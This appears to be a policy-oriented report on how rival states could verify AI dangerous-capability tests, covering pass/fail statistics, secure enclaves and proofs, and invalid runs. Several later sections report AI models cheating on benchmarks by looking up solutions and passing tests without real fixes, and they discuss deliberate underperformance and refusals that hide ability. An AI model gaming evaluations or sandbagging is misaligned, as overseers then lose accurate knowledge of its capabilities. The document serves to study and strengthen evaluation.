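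Other differences make states less likely to overfit. Kaggle contestants can see the test questions and need only guess the labels, while the tested state sees neither. It would also submit perhaps a dozen models a year instead of thousands. A few verdicts may therefore do little harm. But a test of 100 questions is much smaller than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and detailed feedback would quickly cancel the advantage of submitting so few models.

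### What to send back after a fail

The testing state could reserve some questions for a final evaluation and report no results on them before then. Each part of the test would be smaller, so scores would be less accurate at first. If the state splits 1,000 questions in half, the margin on the reserved half is 6.1 points, compared with 4.3 for the full set. But by the formula, the reserved half is more accurate than the full set once the tested state has received six verdicts, or a single aggregate score, on all 1,000 questions. The reserved half works only once, because if the model fails and the tested state learns of it, the next evaluation on those questions will again depend on earlier feedback.

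Dwork and colleagues propose a format, called Thresholdout, that might help in the meantime. A developer first tests a model on its own data. If the model's score on the hidden data is close to that result, the developer receives only a confirmation. Otherwise, it receives the hidden-data score with random noise added. A tested state could use this to check whether its practice questions are a good guide to the secret test. If they are, the check would reveal little else about the test.

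If both states receive only a verdict, the testing state learns less from each evaluation but can trust later verdicts on the same questions for longer. Asymmetric release, which gives the testing state an aggregate score and the tested state only a verdict, can avoid part of this trade-off. The margin of error will still grow as slowly as it would if both states received only a verdict, provided the score never reaches the tested state's developers.

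## What coarser results cost in statistical power

Even if the tested state has had no feedback on the questions, a verdict can be wrong by chance. The 100 questions are a sample from a larger pool, and a dangerous model may happen to get ones it cannot answer. An operating curve gives the probability of a pass for each true rate. If the testing state draws the questions at random from a large pool, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. A model with true rate p then passes the 100-question test with probability

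P(pass) = Σ C(100, x) pˣ (1 − p)^(100 − x), summed over x from 0 to 19.

| True rate | Pass rate with 100 questions (up to 19 right) | Pass rate with 400 questions (up to 79 right) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 15% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 18% | 66% | 84% |
| 20% | 46% | 48% |
| 22% | 28% | 15% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

Suppose the threshold is a true rate of 20 percent. A false pass is a pass for a model above the threshold, and a false fail is a fail for a model below it. With 100 questions, a model at 25 percent gets a false pass 10 percent of the time, so the test's statistical power against it is 90 percent. A model at 15 percent gets a false fail 11 percent of the time. With 400 questions, both error rates fall below 1 percent. Adding questions narrows the range of true rates for which the verdict is in doubt, but a model right at the threshold passes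 almost half the time in either test.

School examiners have the same difficulty with pupils near a grade boundary. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on tests for American schools, covers the consistency of grade categories, which is how often a second test would put a pupil in the same category. Two separate 100-question tests would give an AI model at 15 percent the same verdict about 81 percent of the time, and a model at 20 percent only half the time. A state that demands a retest after a narrow fail therefore has a good chance of a pass, even if the model has not changed.

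Telling a true rate of 15 percent from one of 25 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, takes about 170 questions. Telling 18 from 22 percent takes about 1,080. Such calculations are routine in medicine but fairly new in AI testing. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gave a formula for planning comparisons between two models and calculated that detecting a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time would take about 1,000 questions under plausible assumptions.

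These figures treat the choice of questions as a source of error, which is right only if the states care about more than the questions on the list. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). The usual error bars are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A testing state worries about attacks that are not on its list, so it needs to measure generalized accuracy and has to accept the wider error bars.

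### Where a verdict loses nothing

Releasing the total instead of the verdict would not reduce these error rates. Suppose the two states want to know whether a model's true rate is 15 or 25 percent. A right answer is 1.67 times as likely from the 25 percent model, and a wrong answer is 0.88 times as likely. A list of 100 marks with x right answers is therefore 1.67ˣ × 0.88^(100 − x) times as likely from the more dangerous model. This likelihood ratio depends only on the total, and each extra right answer nearly doubles it.

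By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, the best test fails a model when the likelihood ratio is above some cutoff. No other test with the same rate of false fails has fewer false passes. The ratio rises with the total, so a cutoff on the ratio is equivalent to a cutoff on the total. This holds for any pair of true rates, so comparing the total with 19 is the best test at its error rates, however far above the threshold a dangerous model is. A testing state that held all 100 marks could therefore answer the agreed question no better than one that saw only the verdict.

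The argument assumes that a single number describes the model's skill. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this assumption is. If the total contains all the information in the marks about ability, the chance of a right answer must depend only on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Statisticians call this the Rasch model. The AI model in the running example does not fit it, since it solved half of the control-system questions and only one in 20 of the others.

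The two states can deal with this by agreeing on a better rule for the verdict, because the enclave has all the marks and can calculate the verdict from them in any way. For example, they could fail any model that gets nine or more of the 20 questions right in any one field. A model with a true rate of 20 percent in every field would fail about 5 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 50 percent on control systems and 5 percent elsewhere would fail about 75 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent under the test based on the total. The model in the example, with ten right on control systems, would fail. The verdict still carries at most one bit, but the states have to choose the rule before they see any marks.

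### Where a verdict loses a great deal

A verdict is a poor substitute for the total when the testing state wants to know more than whether the model passed, such as how strong the evidence is. A pass is nine times as likely from a model at 15 percent as from one at 25 percent, but some passing totals are much stronger evidence than others. A total of 3 favours the lower rate by about 40,000 to 1, a total of 14 by 37 to 1, and a total of 19 by only 1.5 to 1. A testing state that saw only the verdict would not know that a pass with a total of 19 is hardly evidence at all.

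A state with a different tolerance for error can also use the total to draw its own conclusion. If an ally of the testing state would accept at most a 1 percent chance of passing a model at 25 percent, its cutoff would be 14 right answers instead of 19. The ally could accept the model in the example if it knew the total, but if it knew only that the model had passed, it could not tell whether the model had met its stricter standard.

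With the total, a state can also calculate a range of plausible true rates. The textbook method works badly for small tests because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many tests of 100 questions and found that the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 14 right out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 8.5 to 22.1 percent, so even this fairly comfortable pass does not rule out a true rate just above the threshold. For 56 right out of 400, it narrows to between 10.9 and 17.7 percent.

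Pass/fail reporting also hides trends, since yearly totals of 8, 11 and 14 all become passes. But the totals are weaker evidence of a trend than they look, because the difference between 8 and 14 has a standard error of about 4.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

### Combining several verdicts

A testing state that receives many verdicts on the same model, each from fresh questions, can estimate the model's true rate from the share of passes. It will need more tests than if it had received totals. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, studied how well someone can estimate an average when each measurement is reduced to one bit. If the measurements follow a bell curve and each bit shows which side of a fixed cutoff a measurement fell on, the share of the information that survives is

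φ(x)² / (Φ(x)(1 − Φ(x))),

where x is the distance from the true average to the cutoff in standard errors, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of x. Totals on a 100-question test follow a bell curve closely enough for the formula to be a good guide.

| Distance from the cutoff | Share of information kept | Verdicts needed to match 100 totals |
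|---|---|---|
| 0 standard errors | 64% (2/π) | 157 |
| 1 standard error | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard errors | 13% | about 760 |
| 3 standard errors | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

A verdict keeps the most information when the model's true rate is at the cutoff, because a pass and a fail are then about equally likely. In the example, a model with a true rate of 28 percent is about two standard errors above the cutoff and fails nearly every time, so another fail reveals little about whether its true rate is 28 or 32 percent. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no other way of turning such a measurement into a single bit keeps more than 2/π of the information.

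This loss applies to estimating the true rate. Kipnis and Duchi note that separate one-bit reports can be enough for an optimal decision rule when the task is instead to choose between a few fixed possibilities, such as 15 and 25 percent.

The testing state could recover some of the loss by moving the cutoff. Kipnis and Duchi prove that after a first batch of results, a single adjustment towards the estimated average is enough to reach 64 percent efficiency over the long run. But a movable cutoff also lets the testing state narrow down a model's total, so the tested state has good reason to refuse it. It would be safer for the enclave to store the totals, add them up and release one verdict on the sum. Four tests of 100 questions would then have the power of one test of 400 on the agreed question, and the testing state would receive one bit instead of four. Between tests, the enclave would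 have to keep the earlier totals sealed, and the tested state would have to leave its model unchanged.

Combining tests on different subjects is harder still without totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends converting each result into a z-score, which is its distance from a reference value in standard errors, and combining the z-scores as Σwz / √(Σw²), where w is the weight of each test. Suppose the limit is 20 correct answers on each of four 100-question tests. A model that scores 16 on every test is one standard error below the limit each time, and with equal weights its combined z-score is −2, which is fairly strong evidence that it is below the limit overall. If it scores 19 on every test, its combined z-score is only −0.5, which is almost no evidence. Pass/fail verdicts would show four passes in both cases.

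### What a total hides

Going from per-item scores to a total makes it harder to compare two models. Suppose each has a true rate of 20 percent, so that the standard error of each score on 100 questions is 4 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. But models usually find the same questions hard. Miller's formula for two models that answer the same questions takes this into account:

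SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 4.0 points, the same improvement as doubling the number of questions. A state with only the totals can't measure the correlation, and Bowyer and colleagues treat such comparisons as if the two sets of marks were independent.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as that of a single model's score. That implies a correlation of about 0.5 when the two models have similar scores. The data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so this finding may not hold for tests that need an expert's judgement.

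This loss of power can change a government's conclusion. Suppose a rival's old model got 14 questions right and its new model gets 22 right on the same 100. From the totals alone, the difference of 8 is about 1.5 standard errors and may well be due to chance. But the same totals could come from very different per-item scores. In one case, the new model solved all 14 questions the old one had solved and eight more. If the two models were equally good, all eight changes would go the same way only 0.8 percent of the time. In another, the new model solved 13 new questions but missed five that the old one had solved. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance nearly 10 percent of the time.

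Paired comparison also makes trends easier to detect. With a correlation of 0.5, the rise from 8 to 14 is 1.9 standard errors instead of 1.4. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to three or more models, as a yearly series would require. However, the testing state has to reuse its questions, and if the tested state receives feedback on them, later scores are less reliable.

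The two states could get most of this benefit without releasing any marks. If the enclave keeps the old model's marks, it can make the paired comparison itself and report only whether the new model is significantly better, which adds one bit to the verdict.

Having all the marks can also mislead a state, because if it looks for many patterns it will find some by chance. If it checks five fields separately, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 23 percent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by counting every comparison a user could have reported. A single question about the total, fixed in advance, does not need that correction.

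### Related questions and faulty ones

A total also doesn't show how much independent evidence is behind it. If ten questions are variations on the same software flaw, a model may get all ten right or all ten wrong depending on whether it can exploit that flaw. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source (here, the software flaw) and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions.

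Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when test problems share templates. The test was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing details in templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small language model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary error bars hardly changed, so in the ten-template case the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

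The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74. If the 100 cyberattack questions came in ten groups of ten with the same correlation, the design effect would be 7.7, and they would provide only as much information as 13 independent questions. A model with a true rate of 25 percent would then pass about a third of the time instead of 10 percent. Weaker correlations raise the false pass rate less. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found a typical correlation of about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. With five groups of 20 questions, that correlation would raise the false pass rate from 10 to about 17 percent.

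The five fields in the example can avoid this problem if every test contains 20 questions from each, because the mix then stays the same from one test to the next. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 58 percent of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, and 99 percent of the time when the mix was fixed.

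The testing state knows which questions are related because it wrote them, but it cannot tell from a total score how strongly the rival model's results on those questions are correlated. It can estimate this correlation by first giving the test to its own models. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of ten randomly chosen systems to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary. The prediction was within 3 percent for a typical system unless all the tasks came from a single project, and three systems were nearly enough. Individual systems differed more, so the estimate might not match a rival's unusual model. Still, it lets the testing state set a suitable cutoff without asking for more information about the rival's model.

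A total also hides faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a mistake, which makes a false pass more likely in a test of dangerous skills. Human reviewers marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid in GSM8K, a widely used mathematics test. If nine of the 100 cyberattack questions had wrong keys, a model with a true rate of 22 percent would score 20 on average, and its chance of a false pass would rise from 28 to about 46 percent.

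Truong and colleagues' *Fantastic Bugs* describes how to find faulty questions from per-item scores. If all the questions measure the same skill, models that do well overall should also do better on each question. The method flags questions that break this pattern, and experts who checked the flagged questions found that up to 84 percent were faulty. It needs per-item scores from many models, so those from one rival model would not be enough. As with related questions, the testing state can do most of this work at home before the test. A question could still be faulty only for the rival's model, for example because the scoring program does not recognise the format of its answers, and the total score would not show this.

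### More questions and repeated answers

Adding questions makes a verdict more reliable while its capacity stays at one bit. The average leak rises, however, because a more accurate verdict reveals more about the model. If true rates of 15 and 25 percent are equally likely, the verdict reveals about 0.5 bits with 100 questions and 0.95 bits with 400. The tested state has little reason to object, since it agreed to release this information. The same increase in questions raises an aggregate score's capacity slightly, from 6.66 to 8.65 bits.

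Good secret questions are expensive, so the enclave could also ask each question several times and average the marks. Repetition reduces the variation in a score that comes from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Wang's statistical model, each source accounts for half of the variance. If that holds at scores as low as 20 percent, asking 100 questions four times each gives about the same precision as asking 160 questions once, and even unlimited repetition gives no more precision than asking 200 questions once.

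Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because pairing their results question by question removes much of the variation that comes from the questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that a difference between two models' totals has to be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

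Setting a model to always give its most likely answer would remove the randomness too, but Miller advises against this because it can change the score. A model that finds a working attack in one attempt in five might never find it under this setting, so the test would miss the danger.

Adding questions does not reduce errors that affect all of them. If an AI model marks the answers, the score depends on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary error bars omit this variation and become less reliable as the number of questions grows. Suppose the choice of marking model typically shifts scores by 3 points. With 100 questions, an ordinary 95 percent interval would contain the true rate 88 percent of the time. With 400 questions, the interval would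 contain it only 72 percent of the time, because the interval is half as wide but the shift is just as large.

The enclave could reduce this error by averaging over several markers and sets of instructions that both states approved beforehand. It also needs to correct for the marker's mistakes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and others on how to allow for an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit, which is close to what a threshold verdict does.

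### Guard bands and a third verdict

A guard band is a safety margin between the limit in the agreement and the cutoff in the test. With the cutoff at 19, a model exactly at the 20 percent threshold passes 46 percent of the time. Lowering the cutoff to 13 reduces this to 5 percent. The verdict still has only two possible values, but the lower cutoff puts the tested state at a disadvantage. A model with a true rate of 15 percent would now fail 65 percent of the time, and the model in the example, with 14 right answers, would also fail.

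With 400 questions, the same protection needs a much smaller guard band. The cutoff would be 66 right answers, or 16.5 percent, and a model at 15 percent would pass 82 percent of the time. A tested state that expects to be below the limit would therefore benefit from a longer test. It can work out its risk of a false fail if it knows the number of questions, the cutoff and how closely the questions are related. The testing state could publish these facts without revealing any questions.

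A three-way verdict avoids putting the whole cost on one side. Under the rule of a pass for 0 to 14, "inconclusive" for 15 to 24 and a fail for 25 or more, the results would be:

| True rate | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46% | 54% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 8% | 79% | 13% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 46% | 54% |

Clear errors become rare, but about half of the models at 15 or 25 percent get no decision. The enclave can settle most of these cases and still give the states only a single pass or fail at the end. If the first 100 questions are inconclusive, it runs 300 more and compares the total for all 400 with the cutoff of 79. A model at 15 or 25 percent then gets the wrong verdict about 1 percent of the time, and the test uses about 250 questions on average.

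### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Sequential testing goes further by checking the evidence after every question. In a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the enclave keeps a running likelihood ratio and stops when the ratio strongly favours one hypothesis. For models at 15 and 25 percent, Wald's method matches the error rates of the 100-question test with about 60 questions on average, though some runs take more than 100.

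The stopping rule has to allow for repeated checks. Someone who calculates an ordinary 95 percent interval after every question and stops as soon as it excludes the threshold will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples a model's answers until the share of faulty ones is clearly above or below a limit, using wider margins that are meant to hold at every check. This can take many questions. By the paper's formula, with a 5 percent risk of error, the procedure would need about 1,200 questions to certify that a model that gets 15 percent of them right is below 20 percent. The formula works for any true rate, whereas Wald's method is designed for two rates chosen in advance.

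*CELEUS* (2026) reduces the number of evaluated samples needed for such guarantees. Its method, the e-process, resembles a series of fair bets against a claimed true rate. If the claim is correct, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of growing the money twentyfold, no matter when the betting stops. The system also uses a second AI model to predict the marks, then checks the questions where the prediction is most likely to be wrong. In experiments, it reached the desired precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer evaluated samples than other methods.

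*CELEUS* counts a question as evaluated only when its correct answer or a judge's mark becomes available, and the tested model must first answer every question in the pool. It would therefore save two governments expert marking time, but the testing state would still have to write just as many questions. Its guarantee about new questions also includes a margin that depends on the size of the pool. With 1,000 questions in the pool and a 2.5 percent risk of error, that margin is 4.7 points, however many questions the experts mark.

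A sequential test can leak more than its verdict if the recipient learns when it stopped. Stopping after 30 questions suggests that the model is far from the limit, while stopping after 300 suggests that it is close. The enclave should therefore keep the number of questions secret and release the verdict at a fixed time.

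## Why a correct verdict may still not be believed

With enough questions, chance rarely produces a wrong verdict unless the model is close to the threshold. But a pass means only that a program counted 19 or fewer right answers in one run. The testing state has to accept five further premises to conclude that its rival's model lacks a dangerous skill.

| Premise | What attestation or a mathematical proof can show | What people still have to judge |
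|---|---|---|
| The right model took the test | The model's weights match an agreed fingerprint | Whether the tested state has a stronger model elsewhere |
| The questions measure the skill | The enclave used the agreed questions | Whether solving them resembles a real attack |
| Elicitation was adequate | Which prompts, tools and time limits the model had | Whether better ones would have got more out of it |
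| The marks were right | The agreed scoring program ran unaltered | Whether that program accepts all correct answers and no others |
| The model did not underperform | Nothing | Whether the score reflects its full ability |

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. The developer or the model itself may also deliberately keep the score below the model's ability, and no proof about the computation can rule that out.

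### What attestation and proofs can show

A developer may want to submit one version of a model for testing and use another. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this temptation exists even in commerce, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one customers want. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest having secure hardware compute a hash of the weights and code during the evaluation and again when the model is in use. If the hashes match, the model in use is the one that was tested. Inspectors could also re-run parts of the training to confirm where the weights came from.

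Scher and Thiergart expected this technology to be ready in one to four years, but were unsure whether existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A matching hash also can't rule out a second model in an undeclared data centre. To detect one, they suggest ordinary intelligence work, such as looking for signs that a country is using far more capable AI than it has submitted. They warn that such signs may be hard to find if the country uses the AI for cyber operations, the skill that the 100-question test measures.

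A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with a particular hash produced the outputs behind a published score, while keeping its weights private. A further proof can cover the marking, so that only the score is revealed. Anyone who later doubts that the developer is using the same model can challenge it to prove that a given reply came from weights with the same hash. Because the proof rests on mathematics, a Chinese ministry would not have to trust an American chipmaker to believe the result.

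However, whoever makes the proof has to run the model on the questions. A tested state that did this on its own computers would see the whole test. It could make the proof inside an enclave instead, but then the secrecy of the questions would again depend on the hardware.

Proving a large model's outputs also takes a prohibitive amount of computing. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds and a 219-gigabyte key file to prove one output of a language model with 250,000 parameters, though checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so at that speed, 100 replies of 1,000 tokens each would take nearly nine years of computing. That work could be divided among many machines, but a model with 100 billion parameters is 400,000 times larger.

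Faster proofs would still support only the parts of the argument about computation. South and colleagues concede that their attestation "is only as useful as the evaluation itself". Scher and Thiergart similarly regard securing an evaluation as a narrow engineering problem and making it effective as a long-term scientific one. They think proving that elicitation was sufficient may be impossible for very advanced systems.

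### Failures that were not the model's fault

Researchers who read transcripts after a test often find that the score was wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in tau-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. In nine tasks, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading.

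The benchmark usually measures the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all five attempts. When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks, the average for 13 agents rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The agents therefore scored under 2 percent on the flawed tasks. Some of the rise may come from the method. The researchers treated a very low success rate as one sign of a flaw, so they could have removed a few tasks that were merely hard, although they checked each task by hand.

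In a test of dangerous skills, impossible questions produce false passes. If half of the 100 cyberattack questions were impossible, a model able to solve 25 percent of the solvable ones would pass about 99 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. Even a model able to solve 40 percent of the solvable ones would pass almost half the time.

Marking errors can be just as harmful. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five tests in which agents operate websites and desktop software. Two AI models reviewed every transcript, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the AI models disagreed on. In 16 cases (10.7 percent), the agent had done the task but the marking program had rejected its solution. In seven more (4.7 percent), the task was impossible. One task was to report the battery level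 of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

The model in the running example got 86 questions wrong. If 10.7 percent of those marks were mistaken, it solved about 23 questions and should have failed. The error rate on a given test could be much higher or lower. Dong and colleagues found five wrongly rejected solutions among 23 failures on WebArena, and none among 24 on WorkArena, where the marking program checks specific database records. They checked only failures, so they did not measure how many successes were undeserved.

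A model can also fail because it declines to try. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), describes 6,390 attempts at hacking challenges by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 percent. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks. Readers who see only a pass rate can't distinguish these failures from inability.

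Suppose a model could solve 25 percent of the cyberattack questions but refuses 30 percent of them, regardless of difficulty. It would answer 17.5 percent correctly on average, and its chance of a false pass would rise from 10 percent to about 70 percent. The testing state could take little comfort from the refusals, because the tested state could retrain its model to stop refusing.

### Successes that the model did not earn

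Transcripts also reveal shortcuts, which raise a score and can cause a false fail. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old evaluation records for them. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it found that GPT-5 had looked up the solution online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice copied from a newer version of the software, and o4-mini passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common.

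Later figures are higher. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an analysis, DeepSWE, which attributed 18 to 25 percent of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro to solutions found in the software's version history. AISI, which defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking an explicit rule, also looked for it in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates include attempts to cheat, so they do not show how many passes were undeserved.

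It can be hard to decide whether a shortcut should count. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o had to use a known software flaw to take a server offline. Instead, it flooded the server with random data, and the server went down. The tested state could fairly argue that its model had not shown the skill, and the testing state could reply that the attack worked. If the result were reported only as a fail, neither side would know there was anything to dispute.

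### Letting a machine read the transcripts

Long transcripts are impractical to read in full, so evaluators increasingly have AI models scan them. Allied governments already share methods for this. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a paper CAISI wrote with AISI and others on how to build and check such scanners. Rival states could also agree on a scanner, run it inside the enclave and release only its conclusion. Adding a "valid" or "invalid" flag would give a verdict three possible outputs instead of two, and nobody would have to see the transcript.

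Current AI scanners miss many flaws in tests. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) compared two scanners with human reviewers. GPT-5.4 detected 93 percent of the cases in which a model could succeed by guessing and 74 percent of tool failures, but only 25 percent of the cases in which unclear formatting instructions could cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 17 percent of the tool failures. These percentages are uncertain because there were few confirmed flaws to test against. The scanners also raised false alarms, often because they lacked information about what the test's designers had intended.

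Scanners did find problems that the human reviewers might have overlooked. In one task from CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results, the model had to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph, but it read the labels directly from the plotting code. However, a scanner looks for the kinds of fault its designers thought of, and a person reading freely may notice others. Even with a better scanner, there would still be some reason to want the transcripts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example from another version of tau-Bench, in which an official agent's instructions contained real questions from the test. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished testing the agent.

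### Access during the test

Before anyone reads a result, the testing state needs to have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access for outside evaluators:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
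| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Minimal |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data and retrain the model on chosen examples | Substantial |
| AL3 | Also inspect and alter all internal calculations | Comprehensive |

Charnock and colleagues argue that giving evaluators more access to a model reduces the number of dangerous capabilities they miss and makes outsiders more willing to trust the result. Prompts can cover only a tiny part of what someone might ask a model, and retraining can bring out abilities that prompts do not. A model's reasoning can show whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. They base this argument on earlier research and expert opinion, and do not measure how many capabilities evaluators miss at each level of access.

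A verdict is also less convincing if the evaluators had little time or computing power. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the EU's code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept performing better as they used many times more tokens. A pass in a test that used little computing power is therefore weak evidence about what a government could do with much more.

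A test can use more access to the model without releasing a more detailed result. The testing state's program could retrain the model inside the enclave, try thousands of prompts and still release only a pass or fail. Scher and Thiergart caution that such evaluations would make it much more complex to specify which code both sides approve. Human testers also read each reply before deciding what to try next, whereas a program written in advance can only follow strategies its programmers foresaw.

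### How much doubt weakens a pass

Suppose the testing state wants to know whether a model is safe, with a true rate of 15 percent, or dangerous, with a true rate of 25 percent. In the 100-question test, the pass rates are 0.89 and 0.10, so a pass favours "safe" by 8.9 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the run was invalid in a way that always yields a pass, for example because the model's tools did not work. The pass rates become

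safe: 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 = 0.912

dangerous: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.28

and the ratio falls to 3.3 to 1. If the testing state thought both possibilities equally likely before the test, a pass now leaves a 23 percent chance that the model is dangerous instead of 10 percent.

Adding questions does little to fix this. With 400 questions and no invalid runs, a pass would favour "safe" by more than 100 to 1. With a 20 percent chance of an invalid run, the ratio is only 4.8 to 1, and even a perfect test could not exceed 5 to 1. Once a test is reasonably long, the testing state gains more from making invalid runs less likely than from adding questions.

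A scanner for invalid runs could recover part of the loss. Suppose it detects 74 percent of invalid runs and wrongly flags 11 percent of valid ones, as GPT-5.4 did for tool failures in single transcripts. If the enclave discards flagged runs, the chance that a remaining run is invalid drops from 20 percent to about 7 percent, and a pass favours "safe" by about 5.6 to 1.

The calculation assumes that invalid runs are equally common for safe and dangerous models, but a state with something to hide has more reason to submit the wrong model. If half the tests of dangerous models were invalid and no tests of safe ones were, a pass would favour "safe" by only 1.6 to 1. The testing state cannot measure how likely a test is to be invalid, so two officials who agree on all the statistics may still disagree about how strongly a pass suggests that a model is safe.

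### Three audiences

The testing state is the audience most likely to doubt a pass. It wrote the questions and can try them on its own models, so it can check the answer key and judge whether the questions measure the right skill. But it cannot see whether anything went wrong during the run. A few facts about the session would help, such as how often the model refused, ran out of time or got a tool error. Each count from 0 to 100 can carry as much information as an aggregate score, and a statement that refusals stayed below an agreed number can carry as much as a verdict.

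The tested state will doubt a fail. If every run is valid, a dangerous model fails with probability 0.90 and a model that is not dangerous fails with probability 0.11, so a fail favours "dangerous" by 8.2 to 1. If there is a 20 percent chance that the test would fail any model, the ratio drops to 3.2 to 1. The tested state might suspect that the questions were too easy, that they concerned harmless knowledge, or that the answers had been left where the model could find them. It may also know from its own tests that the fail is right and still dispute it in public, and a bare verdict gives the testing state little evidence to respond with.

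An evaluator would normally settle such a dispute by showing the developer what happened. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government testing bodies, notes that developers may need detailed findings to improve their models. Between rival states, however, the tested state would learn from those details how to pass the next test. For sensitive questions, the guidance recommends describing how the evaluators wrote and checked them, and possibly publishing artificial examples. That would help the tested state judge whether the test was reasonable, but the state would still have to trust that the real questions resembled the examples.

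Third states and domestic critics see neither the test nor the model. They may suspect that the two governments want the model to pass so that their agreement survives, or that officials have misunderstood a technical result. A signed attestation lets outside experts confirm which program ran, but it does not show whether that program was a good test. The AAIMES guidance calls for evaluators to publish their purpose, methods, margins of error and conflicts of interest. The two states could publish most of this before the test, including how often models of different abilities would pass, without revealing any questions or scores.

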